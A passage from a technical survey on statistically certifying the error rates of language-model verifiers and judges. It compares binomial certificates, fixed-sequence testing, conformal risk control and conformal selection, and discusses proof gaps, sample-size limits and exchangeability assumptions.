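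The procedure doesn't need to split δ among the thresholds because it stops at the first one it fails to certify. Suppose some thresholds on the list have a selective error above α. The procedure must certify the earliest of these before it can certify any of the others. Which one is earliest doesn't depend on the sample, so a single test at level δ limits the probability of certifying any of them to at most δ. The argument works even if selective error sometimes rises as the threshold gets stricter.

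If the procedure tests thresholds in the natural order, from strictest to most permissive, it often stops at the first test because the strictest threshold accepts fewer solutions than the floor. Balaji points out that a sequence starting with nine accepted solutions can never certify a target below 23% at δ = 10%. Even when the first threshold accepts enough solutions, a few high-confidence mistakes can stop the procedure early.

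Balaji's own procedure, FS-floor, starts further down the list. It takes its thresholds from the scores of separate training solutions and begins at the first one expected to accept c times the minimum number. Starting at the minimum (c = 1) works badly because a single error then ends the test. Balaji therefore chose c by simulation, using the training data to estimate how well the score ranks solutions. The guarantee still holds because the thresholds, their order and the starting point are all settled before anyone looks at a calibration grade.

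### How often a small sample yields a certificate

Balaji tested these procedures on seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using five kinds of score and about 37,000 graded solutions. The main comparison covers 21 pairs of model and score, with δ at 10% and up to twenty thresholds. Balaji set the targets relative to each model's own error rate, because a model can meet any target above that rate by accepting everything.

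With a target of three quarters of the model's error rate, the standard procedure (splitting δ) issued a certificate for at most 10% of calibration samples in 15 of the 21 pairs. Mean coverage was 5%, counting samples without a certificate as zero. The procedure usually accepted either nothing or a large share of the solutions, so a user would rarely see coverage near 5%. The best pair, a classifier reading the internal activations of Qwen3.5-4B, received a certificate for 62% of samples, with mean coverage of 39%.

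At an absolute target of 5%, no score reached 0.1% coverage. With twenty thresholds, certifying one at this target requires 104 accepted solutions without an error, and four of the seven models have fewer than 104 solutions in their calibration sets.

Accurate models are hard to certify because a useful target has to be below their already low error rate. Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 9% of problems and had 74 calibration problems. Certifying even that rate would require 58 accepted solutions with no errors, but about seven of the 74 were wrong. Across the seven models, though, coverage was more closely related to how well the score ranked right solutions above wrong ones than to the model's accuracy. Two alternatives to the Clopper–Pearson limit gave no higher coverage for any of the 21 pairs, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the low coverage.

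FS-floor had higher coverage than the standard procedure for every pair at all three targets. The table gives averages over the 21 pairs.

| Target, as a share of the model's error rate | Coverage, δ split | Coverage, FS-floor | Samples with a certificate, δ split | Samples with a certificate, FS-floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 5% | 16% | 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% | 1% | 7% |

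The gain comes from both the starting point and the fixed order. At the 75% target, cutting the split thresholds from twenty to five raised coverage only from 5% to 7%. Testing only FS-floor's first threshold gave 10% coverage, and continuing down the list raised it to 16%.

Grading more problems helps if the score is good enough at ranking right solutions above wrong ones. Balaji simulated a prover that is wrong 16% of the time, with a target error rate of 12%. When the score ranked a right solution above a wrong one with probability 0.76, FS-floor issued a certificate for most samples once there were about 200 graded problems, and it covered half the solutions once there were about 500. When that probability was 0.66, FS-floor certified fewer than half even with 3,000 graded problems.

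### The reliability of an issued certificate

The guarantee counts a calibration sample that yields no certificate as a success, because a verifier that accepts nothing cannot accept a mistake. But users rely only on certificates that are issued, and Balaji shows that the probability that an issued certificate is wrong can be much higher than δ.

Let P be the probability that the procedure issues a certificate. It can fail only when it issues one, so the overall probability of failure is P multiplied by the probability that an issued certificate is wrong. The guarantee limits this product to δ. Therefore

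probability that an issued certificate is wrong ≤ δ / P.

If δ is 10% and 28% of samples yield a certificate, up to 36% of those certificates could be wrong. If only 10% of samples yield a certificate, the bound is 100%, which offers no protection. For example, a procedure that ignored the data, accepted everything 10% of the time and otherwise abstained would satisfy the guarantee even if every certificate it issued were wrong.

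Real test sets are too small to show whether a particular certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated scores for which the true selective error is known. For each setting, Balaji drew 20,000 calibration samples and applied the standard procedure with δ split. In a favourable setting, with 154 graded solutions and a score that ranked well, 56% of samples yielded a certificate and only 0.3% of those certificates were wrong.

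In a harder setting, the prover was wrong 22% of the time, the target error rate was 11%, and there were 78 graded solutions. Only 0.4% of samples yielded a certificate, and roughly 50 of those 72 certificates (69%) were wrong. The overall failure rate across all samples was 0.25%, far below the permitted 10%.

The minimum sample helps to explain this result. At an 11% target, testing twenty thresholds requires at least 46 accepted solutions with no errors, well over half of the 78. In this simulation, a verifier that accepts that many has a true selective error of about 11%, the same as the target. Stricter thresholds would bring the error comfortably below the target, but they accept too few solutions to pass. When a certificate is issued, it is therefore mostly because the sample was unusually lucky.

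For half of the wrong certificates in that setting, the selective error exceeded the target by a relative 11% or less, which means an error of at most about 12% instead of 11%. In the most extreme setting, only two of the 20,000 samples yielded a certificate, and both were wrong, with selective errors more than 50% above the target.

FS-floor issues certificates more often, which helps, but it does not control this conditional failure rate either. In the simulated settings where at least 40% of samples yielded a certificate, 6% to 11% of those certificates were wrong. Balaji recommends reporting a procedure's coverage together with how often it issues a certificate. The simulation that sets c also predicts this frequency before anyone grades a calibration solution. At the 75% target, its predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average, but they ranked the 21 pairs fairly well.

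### Certified judges

The same tests work for language models that judge open-ended writing, if people supply the calibration labels. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, certified judges that pick the better of two responses, counting a disagreement with the majority of human annotators as an error. To estimate confidence, they simulated several annotators by prompting the model with a different set of example preferences for each, then averaged the probabilities it gave. Confidence was low when the simulated annotators disagreed.

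Jung and colleagues arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judged first. If its confidence fell below its threshold, the case went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 also abstained, to GPT-4. They set each judge's threshold by fixed-sequence testing on the cases where the earlier judges had abstained, and gave each judge a third of δ. The cascade's error is a weighted average of the three judges' errors, so it cannot exceed α if each judge's error is at most α.

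The table compares this with two simpler rules for GPT-4 alone, using 500 calibration cases, δ at 10% and 1,000 random splits of the data. Success means that agreement with people on the test cases reached the target.

| Rule for the threshold | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Summaries: success | Chat responses, 85% target: coverage | Chat responses: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, confidence at least equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
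| GPT-4, measured error below α | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the binomial limit | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second rule misses the target about half the time, because a measured error just below α is about as likely to understate the true rate as to overstate it. Using the binomial limit raises the success rate to the guaranteed 90%. It lowers coverage only slightly here, since 500 cases are enough for targets this loose. The cascade also succeeded in more than 90% of splits when the responses came from models absent from the calibration data, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

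*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) singles out this work among guarantees for model judges and notes that it covers only comparisons between two responses. *SCOPE* addresses the same task with a different confidence score, based on asking the judge about each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for either position.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) moves from judging preferences to judging answers to factual questions. Its judge decides whether an answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. It first uses only what it learned in training. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and judges again with the top three results. If its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, it abstains. For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the number of errors among the verdicts it gives is again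 binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson limit applies unchanged.

Searching greatly increased coverage. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with a 20% error target, coverage rose from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Asking the judge to reconsider without new evidence gave only 7% coverage on HotpotQA. Across all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, the average error stayed at or below the target.

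However, the thresholds behind these headline figures have no proven guarantee. Badshah and colleagues had 1,000 calibration questions per dataset and searched every pair of observed uncertainty values, up to a million pairs, for the one with the highest coverage. They tested each pair at the full δ of 5%. They also report a version that splits δ over all the pairs, for which the guarantee holds.

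| Dataset | Target | Coverage, uncorrected search | Coverage, δ split over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 20% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 74% | 30% |

Badshah and colleagues argue that this correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases and so rarely fail independently. They expect that a valid method could reach coverage much closer to the uncorrected figures. That is plausible, and the measured error supports it, but a low average error over 100 splits is weaker evidence than a bound that holds for 95% of calibration samples. Testing a short list of pairs in a fixed order, as in *Learn then Test*, would avoid dividing the allowed failure probability among a million pairs.

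The certificate also depends on the labels. For the main results, another language model decided whether each answer matched the reference. When Badshah and colleagues required an exact text match instead, coverage on NQ-Open at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero for one judge, because correct answers worded differently counted as wrong. In any certificate of this kind, α limits disagreement with the grader that labeled the calibration set, even where that grader is wrong.

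The bound covers both kinds of wrong verdict, calling a wrong answer correct and calling a correct answer wrong. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and calls 200 answers correct. If all 100 mistakes are among those 200, half of the answers it approves are wrong, even though its overall error rate is 10%. A user who acts only on approvals should therefore measure the error rate among approved answers, which is the selective error of a verifier that either accepts or abstains.

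## Conformal risk control and conformal selection

A binomial certificate limits how often a calibration sample gives a false bound on the error rate. Most conformal methods instead bound the error rate averaged over calibration samples and new cases. This guarantee is weaker but usually requires fewer graded solutions. A short proof establishes it for joint error. The same guarantee has been claimed for selective error with two recent methods, but their proofs contain a gap.

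### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction needs a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a label fits a case badly. Suppose a verifier gives each solution a score s between 0 and 1 for being correct. The label "correct" can then have nonconformity 1 − s, and the label "wrong" nonconformity s. With n graded solutions and a target α, the procedure has three steps:

1. For each graded solution, compute the nonconformity of its true grade.
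2. Sort these n numbers and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new solution, output the set of all labels whose nonconformity is at most q.

With 99 graded solutions and α at 10%, q is the 90th smallest number. If the graded and new solutions are exchangeable, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is the set coverage. If k exceeds n, the procedure has too little data for the target, so it always outputs both labels.

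### A verifier with two labels

With two labels, the prediction set can be {correct}, {wrong}, {correct, wrong} or empty. A verifier can accept a solution only when the set is {correct}. If q is 0.3, for example, it accepts solutions that score at least 0.7, and a solution that scores 0.5 gets an empty set.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a binary classifier should decline to answer, and distinguishes two reasons for declining. If the prediction set contains both labels, the classifier cannot tell which is correct. If the set is empty, the new example does not resemble the earlier ones under either label.

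When the verifier accepts a wrong solution, the set is {correct} and the true label is missing from it. That happens with probability at most α, so joint error is at most α. Selective error is joint error divided by coverage, which gives

selective error ≤ α / coverage.

If α is 10% and the verifier accepts 61.2% of solutions, as in the running example, up to 16.3% of the accepted solutions could be wrong. With the weaker prover, coverage is 19.8% and the limit rises to 50.5%, so half of the accepted solutions could be wrong despite a 90% guarantee on the sets. Lowering α usually reduces coverage too, which offsets some of the benefit.

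The bound is often loose because α also allows for empty sets and for correct solutions labelled {wrong}. An empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does, so one can subtract the probability of an empty set from α before dividing. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, earlier papers used several formulas for the error among single-label sets, and none was right for its setting. One of them holds when the predictor keeps learning from each new case, but it is only approximately right with a fixed calibration set, where a rigorous version also needs a failure probability like δ.

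### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control replaces "the set misses the true label" with any loss between 0 and 1. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on graded case i when the threshold is λ, with higher values of λ being stricter. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the worst possible loss on the new case. The expected loss on that case is then at most α, provided no case's loss rises as the threshold tightens.

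Joint error meets this condition. Its loss is 1 if the verifier accepts a wrong solution and 0 otherwise, and a stricter threshold can only turn a 1 into a 0. With 100 graded solutions and α at 5%, the method can accept up to four wrong ones, because (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof that shows where the condition is used. Suppose we also knew the new solution's grade and chose the most permissive threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 solutions was at most α. That threshold doesn't depend on which solution is the new one, so the expected loss on the new solution is at most α. The real method assumes the new solution has the largest possible loss, so its threshold is at least as strict as this hypothetical one. If a stricter threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss at the real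 threshold is also at most α.

Selective error doesn't fit this scheme directly, because it is a ratio whose denominator changes with the threshold. The usual fix is to give each accepted mistake a loss of 1 − α, each accepted correct answer a loss of −α, and everything else a loss of 0. The expected loss is then at most 0 exactly when selective error is at most α, as long as the verifier accepts something.

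But this loss can rise or fall as the threshold tightens. Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that tightening the threshold past a wrong answer lowers the loss from 1 − α to 0, while tightening it past a right answer raises the loss from −α to 0. The last step of the proof then fails, because a stricter threshold can raise selective error, as it did in the table of ten solutions.

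### An error budget and a gap in its proof

*SCOPE*, the method for judging pairs of responses in both orders, uses this loss as a budget. It adds up the losses on the calibration set and requires that

errors − α × acceptances ≤ −1.

The procedure chooses the most permissive threshold that passes. At α = 10%, each accepted right answer adds 0.1 to the margin and each accepted wrong answer subtracts 0.9. The requirements are much less demanding than those of a binomial test.

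| Errors among the accepted cases | Acceptances needed, SCOPE | Acceptances needed, one binomial test (δ = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 20 | 38 |
| 2 | 30 | 52 |
| 3 | 40 | 65 |

SCOPE also makes no correction for the number of thresholds it tries. Its theorem bounds the probability that an accepted judgement is wrong at α, if calibration and new cases are exchangeable. This probability is taken over the draw of both the calibration set and the new case.

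In its appendix proof, SCOPE states that the expected loss on the new case equals the expected average loss over all n + 1 cases at the chosen threshold. Exchangeability would give this equality if the threshold depended on all n + 1 cases in the same way, but SCOPE fits the threshold to the n calibration cases alone and picks one at which their loss is low. A proof along the lines of conformal risk control would compare this threshold with one chosen from all n + 1 cases, and would need monotonicity for that comparison. SCOPE's proof makes no such comparison and never uses monotonicity.

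A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. There are ten calibration cases, α is 10%, the judge is wrong 20% of the time, and the score is unrelated to whether the judge is right. The budget can reach −1 only if SCOPE accepts all ten cases and the judge is right on all of them, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. SCOPE then accepts every new case, and 20% of them are wrong. Otherwise it accepts nothing. The selective error is therefore 20%, twice the target.

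The theorem would still fail with more calibration data. With an uninformative score, 20% of accepted cases are wrong at any threshold, and SCOPE will sometimes accept cases because of a lucky calibration sample. Without assumptions about the score, no rule that accepts new cases after at least some calibration samples can guarantee that at most a share α of accepted cases are wrong, averaged over calibration samples. Binomial certificates avoid this problem by counting a calibration sample that yields no certificate as a success.

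SCOPE took the step from *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same budget for answering questions and for passing hard questions to a second model. The proof in *LEC* contains the same equality and cites conformal risk control for it, but doesn't mention the monotonicity condition.

SCOPE nevertheless did well in its experiments, which used informative scores and far more data. The experiments used 2,000 pairs of responses from each of three human-preference benchmarks, half of them for calibration. The table gives coverage at a 10% target, averaged over 1,000 random splits.

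| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The average error among accepted judgements was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve cases. Without abstention, it ranged from 12% to 27%. Choosing the threshold by measured error alone gave an average error of 10.1% to 12.4%, usually with lower coverage. However, that comparison also used a weaker confidence score. At a 5% target, Qwen2.5-7B could judge only 1.8% of the MT-Bench pairs.

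These averages are so close to the target that many individual splits probably exceeded it. They also come from settings where SCOPE could accept hundreds of cases, so a margin of one error hardly mattered. The small example is a better guide to what happens with a hundred graded proofs and a mediocre score.

Lin and Dong use almost the same budget but claim control only as the calibration set grows without limit. They also accept a threshold only if every stricter one passes, so a single threshold that passes by luck isn't enough. With a 15% target, the average error was 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The method answered 46.2% of the questions on CoQA and 58.7% on MedMCQA.

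### Stability and finite grids

Angelopoulos keeps a finite-sample guarantee by measuring how much the choice of threshold depends on single cases. He removes each case in turn, chooses the threshold from the others, and records the loss on the removed case. The procedure is β-stable if, in expectation, the average of these losses is at most β above the average loss at the threshold chosen from all the cases. The expected loss on a new case is then at most β above the level that the full-data threshold achieves. Ordinary conformal risk control is the special case in which monotonicity makes β zero.

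For selective classification, Angelopoulos proves that

β ≤ 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one case is removed. K tends to be small if the error rate among accepted cases crosses the target once and cleanly. If it hovers near the target over a long stretch of the ranking, removing a single case can move the threshold a long way.

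This bound concerns the budget loss, so turning it into a bound on selective error means dividing by coverage:

selective error ≤ α + β / coverage.

Angelopoulos's statement for selective error omits the division by coverage. The omission makes little difference when coverage is high, but a lot when it is low. After the division, a β of 0.006 adds 1 percentage point at 60% coverage and 12 points at 5%. The uninformative score in the SCOPE example is an extreme case, because its coverage shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows.

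In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006 by resampling the calibration data. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with the uncorrected method and slightly above it with the corrected one. Angelopoulos does not prove that the resampling estimate is reliable, leaving that to future work.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, limit the number of thresholds instead. They start from a known counterexample in which every threshold but the last has the same high expected loss, and the losses at different thresholds are independent. The method picks the first threshold whose calibration loss is low enough, so each extra bad threshold is another chance to pick one whose expected loss is too high. Suppose each bad threshold has an expected loss of 20%, the target is 10% and there are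 50 calibration cases. Their formula then gives an overall expected loss of 3.4% with ten bad thresholds, because the method usually reaches the safe last one, and 16.9% with 100.

For independent cases, m thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

√(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n · ln(2m))).

The last threshold must have an expected loss of at most α, which holds if it accepts nothing. With 100 thresholds, the expected loss exceeds α by at most 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. For this selection rule, the excess can be of the order of √(ln m / n), where m is the number of thresholds and n the number of calibration cases, so a better proof would not remove it.

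With 100 hand-graded mathematics solutions and twenty thresholds, the formula gives an excess of 15 points, and bounding selective error would again require dividing by coverage. A binomial certificate is more useful at this sample size.

### Conformal selection

Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, works on a batch of new cases and compares each one with cases known to be wrong. In the version that Balaji tested, the calibration set contains n₀ wrong solutions, and each new solution gets the p-value

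p = (1 + number of known wrong solutions that score at least as high) / (n₀ + 1).

A low p-value means the solution outscores nearly all the known wrong solutions. If the new solution is wrong, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n₀ + 1 wrong solutions, so its p-value is at or below α with probability at most α. Accepting a solution whenever p ≤ α therefore bounds the false-acceptance rate, but not selective error.

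The second stage is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995 for testing many hypotheses at once. It sorts the p-values of the m solutions in the batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the k solutions with the smallest p-values. Suppose α is 10%, the batch has ten solutions, and the five smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, with the rest at 0.20 or more. The fifth p-value equals its limit of 0.05, and the remaining five exceed their limits, which run from 0.06 to 0.10, so the procedure accepts five solutions.

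Conformal selection controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong solutions among those accepted in a batch, with the share counted as zero when nothing is accepted. For a batch of one, this rate equals joint error. For a large batch in which the procedure almost always accepts many solutions, it is close to selective error. Counting batches with no acceptances as zero makes the guarantee possible when the score is uninformative. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses the same convention for losses between 0 and 1, dividing the batch's total loss by the number of acceptances or by one, whichever is larger.

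Conformal Alignment (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies conformal selection to the outputs of language models. Here, an output is "wrong" if it fails a chosen standard, such as agreement with a reference answer.

Balaji points out that conformal selection can be unable to accept anything when few mistakes are known. With n₀ known mistakes, the p-values are multiples of 1/(n₀ + 1), so with 25 the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or 3.8%. At α = 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the kth smallest p-value reaches 3.8% only when k is at least 38.5% of the batch, so the procedure accepts at least that share or nothing. Balaji calls the general form of this requirement the lattice condition.

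With fewer than nine known mistakes, no solution can pass at a 10% target, however good the verifier is. A 2% target requires at least 49 known mistakes, and if the prover is wrong 5% of the time, finding that many means grading about 980 solutions. Balaji calls this perverse, since a more accurate prover makes fewer mistakes to calibrate with.

Six of Balaji's seven models had between 6 and 24 mistakes in their calibration sets. With the target set at each model's own error rate, the procedure accepted nothing in 74% of runs on average. For Qwen3-8B, the minimum number of acceptances was larger than the number of solutions in the test set. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, had 108 calibration mistakes, and the procedure accepted solutions in 79% to 100% of runs.

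Having few calibration mistakes is much less of a problem for conformal selection in its original form than Balaji's results suggest, because the original p-values use a different denominator. Jin and Candès, and Conformal Alignment after them, count the high-scoring wrong cases in the same way but divide by n + 1, where n is the size of the whole calibration set. Such a p-value bounds the probability that a single case is wrong and scores this well. With 125 graded solutions, 25 of them wrong, the smallest p-value is 1/126, and the minimum share of the batch falls from 38.5% to 7.9%. Balaji's version is stricter than the target requires because it does not account for most solutions being right. If 20% of a batch is wrong, it holds the false discovery rate to about 2% when the user asked for 10%.

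### Average and high-probability guarantees

Suppose the 100 schools from the earlier example use conformal risk control instead, aiming for a joint error of 2%. The guarantee would allow 90 of them to have a joint error of 1% and the other 10 to have 11%, since the average is 2%. A high-probability guarantee limits how often schools miss the target but not by how much, and neither guarantee implies the other.

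A guarantee that holds on average over calibration samples suits an organisation that calibrates many verifiers and cares about the total number of mistakes. A single school has only one calibration sample and would learn more from a high-probability guarantee, but that takes more data. At a 2% target, conformal risk control can start accepting solutions with 49 graded examples, provided it accepts none of the wrong ones. A binomial certificate for selective error requires 114 accepted solutions without a mistake. These requirements differ because the two methods control different types of error as well as giving different types of guarantee.

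Angelopoulos compared the two kinds of guarantee on ImageNet. *Learn then Test*, with δ at 10%, gave stricter thresholds than either version of conformal risk control, and its results varied more from one calibration sample to the next.

A bound on selective error alone can still leave the user with a verifier that hardly ever accepts. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore certify three quantities together, with probability at least 1 − δ:

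- The average loss among accepted cases is at most α.
- The system accepts at least a minimum share of cases, which the user sets in advance.
- The system's utility is at least a stated amount.

Utility is the average value of the accepted cases minus the average cost of abstaining. If an accepted correct solution is worth $10, an accepted wrong one is worth nothing, and each abstention costs $2, the verifier in the running example has a utility of $5.22 per solution.

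The method requires independent cases and a list of candidate thresholds fixed before certification. For each candidate, it computes three confidence bounds. The loss bound uses the same quantity as SCOPE's budget but adds a margin for chance that depends on how much the losses vary and on the number of candidates. The method then picks the passing candidate with the highest guaranteed utility. If none passes, it reports that the request is infeasible.

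Certification is harder when the minimum share of cases that must be accepted, π, is low, because few accepted cases are available to estimate the loss. The standard construction uses only the range of the losses, and its margin is proportional to 1/π. Yu and Liu reduce this factor to 1/√π. For a minimum of 10%, it falls from 10 to about 3.2.

On COCO, a set of photographs in which a model labels every pixel, Yu and Liu's method certified a range of acceptance rates 22 percentage points wider than the standard construction did. On ADE20K, another image-labelling dataset, they scored each image as a success or a failure, and the simpler method did better. A verifier's answer is also either right or wrong, but Yu and Liu did not test verifiers. Their certificate also counts "infeasible" as a success, so the bound of δ/P on the chance that an issued certificate is wrong applies to it.

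### Calibration with partly verified data

All these methods need graded cases, and grading is often the main cost. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that split conformal prediction can sometimes return exactly the same sets without many of the grades.

In their setting, a model produces many candidate solutions to each problem and a score ranks them. The aim is to choose r so that the top r candidates include at least one acceptable solution with probability 1 − α. The nonconformity of a calibration problem is the rank of its first acceptable candidate. Conformal prediction needs only the k-th smallest of these ranks, so if a problem's first acceptable candidate comes later than that, we need to know only that it does, not its exact rank.

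The procedure checks the top candidate for every problem, then the second candidate for each problem still without an acceptable one, and so on. It stops as soon as the remaining grades can no longer change the k-th smallest rank. In one example with five problems, four have their first acceptable candidates at ranks 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the search for the fifth would take ten checks. The smallest r that works for four of the five problems is 2. Complete grading takes 17 checks and the new procedure takes nine, while the minimum needed to determine r is seven. Yu and colleagues prove that when the target for set coverage is high and r is finite, their procedure always takes fewer than twice the minimum number of checks.

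The tests on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, used 256 candidate solutions per problem, 300 calibration problems and α at 20%. The average number of checks fell from 10,961 to 2,878 for solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 8,420 to 1,523 for a 3-billion-parameter model. Across the five main comparisons, which also covered document retrieval and the choice of model settings, the method used 15% to 82% fewer checks than grading one calibration problem at a time with the same stopping rule.

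The method guarantees that the returned set contains an acceptable candidate, but not that any particular candidate is right. For the smaller Llama model, the set held 31 solutions on average, and someone still has to find a correct one among them. This guarantee therefore cannot replace a bound on selective error.

Binomial certificates reduce grading in a simpler way. Solutions that score below the threshold being tested don't enter the error count, so they don't need to be graded. With fixed-sequence testing, a grader can start with the highest-scoring solutions, work downwards, and stop when a threshold fails.

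## Exchangeability and what an average guarantee leaves open

Binomial certificates assume that cases are independent, while conformal methods assume only that they are exchangeable. Both guarantees describe averages over many cases, and neither applies when later cases come from a different distribution.

### Exchangeable but not independent

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Suppose a teacher shuffles ten solutions, three of them wrong, and turns them over one at a time. The chance that the first is wrong and the second right is 3/10 × 7/9 = 7/30, and the chance of the opposite order is 7/10 × 3/9, which is also 7/30. The same holds for every other reordering, so the solutions are exchangeable. They are not independent, because if the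 first is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong falls from 3/10 to 2/9.

*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) gives an example of dependence in the other direction. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%. Someone picks one of them at random and tosses it twice. "Heads, then tails" and "tails, then heads" each have a probability of 9%, so the tosses are exchangeable. But a head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 82%, because it suggests that the coin is the one that favors heads.

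Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, explains that by de Finetti's theorem every infinite exchangeable sequence consists of independent draws from a distribution that is itself random, as in the coin example. A finite exchangeable sequence, such as the shuffled solutions, may not have this form. Vovk also reviews a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman that assuming independence as well could improve prediction sets only to a limited extent.

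### The rank argument

With 99 graded solutions and α at 10%, split conformal prediction sets q to the 90th smallest nonconformity among them. Suppose that no two values are equal. Set coverage then follows in three steps:

1. The set for a new solution contains the true label if that label's nonconformity is at most q. This happens exactly when the new value is among the 90 smallest of all 100.
2. The 100 values are exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
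3. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90/100.

Only the second step uses exchangeability. The argument works for any score, however poor, and any distribution of cases. Ties can only raise set coverage.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the same procedure as a series of tests. For each possible label, one attaches it to the new solution and tests whether the 100 cases could be an exchangeable sequence. The labels that pass form the prediction set. A verifier accepts a solution when the label "wrong" fails this test and "correct" passes.

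But the label "wrong" could also fail because the new solution comes from a different source, such as another prover. The procedure treats every failure as evidence against the label, which is justified only if exchangeability holds for the true label.

Tibshirani and colleagues also show how much the coverage guarantee depends on the random order of the cases. If a method guarantees set coverage for every exchangeable distribution, the guarantee must still hold after someone reveals all 100 cases but not which one is new.

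### What has to be exchangeable for a verifier

For a verifier, exchangeability must hold for whole cases, each made up of a problem, the prover's solution, its grade and its score, and not only for the problems. The same prover must write the calibration solutions and the later ones under the same sampling rule, and the grading standard and the verifier must not change. The verifier also can't have trained on the calibration solutions, because its scores for them would then differ systematically from its scores for new ones.

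Grading several solutions to each problem saves effort, but those solutions are dependent. Suppose a prover always solves 80% of problems and never solves the other 20%. The verifier accepts everything, and the user wants to certify an error rate of at most 10% with δ at 10%. As calculated earlier, 22 accepted solutions without an error are enough. The chance of seeing no errors is 0.8²², or 0.7%, if the solutions answer 22 different problems, but it rises to 0.8², or 64%, if there are eleven solutions to each of two problems. In the second case, the user would issue a false certificate for 64% of samples instead of at most 10%.

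The rank argument also fails, because several calibration solutions can come from the same problem, while the new solution comes from a problem that none of them share. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) avoids this by combining repeated samples into a single case. The system answers each question several times, say ten. Mouzouni ranks the distinct answers by frequency and records the rank of the highest-ranked acceptable one. Each question then contributes one number, so only the questions need to be exchangeable.

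A change in the sampling rule can also break exchangeability, even if the prover and the problems stay the same. Suppose the user calibrates on single solutions, but later has the prover write nine solutions to each problem and submits one with the most common answer. Each solution has a 60% chance of reaching one particular wrong answer on half of the problems, and a 20% chance on the rest. All other solutions are right.

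| | Single solutions | Most common answer of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the harder half | 60% | 73% |
| Wrong on the easier half | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong overall | 40% | 38% |
| Share of mistakes from the harder half | 75% | 97% |

The overall error rate hardly changes, but nearly all the remaining mistakes are now ones the prover makes consistently. Mouzouni warns that when the most frequent answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer look more certain. A verifier that uses agreement between samples as its score may therefore accept more of these mistakes than expected from the calibration set.

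### A blind spot that the sample misses

A graded sample can be representative on average and still contain no examples of a rare case. Suppose one in 1,000 of the prover's solutions falls in a blind spot. The chance that 1,000 independent graded solutions include none of these is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 100 graded solutions, the chance is about 90%. The user would have to grade about 3,000 solutions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

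The certificate is still valid. The blind spot adds only 0.1 percentage points to joint error and, at the running example's coverage of 61.2%, about 0.16 points to selective error, so a certificate for a 2% target can be correct with the blind spot included. Finding one example would add only one error to the count, and raising the threshold might not exclude that example because its score is high.

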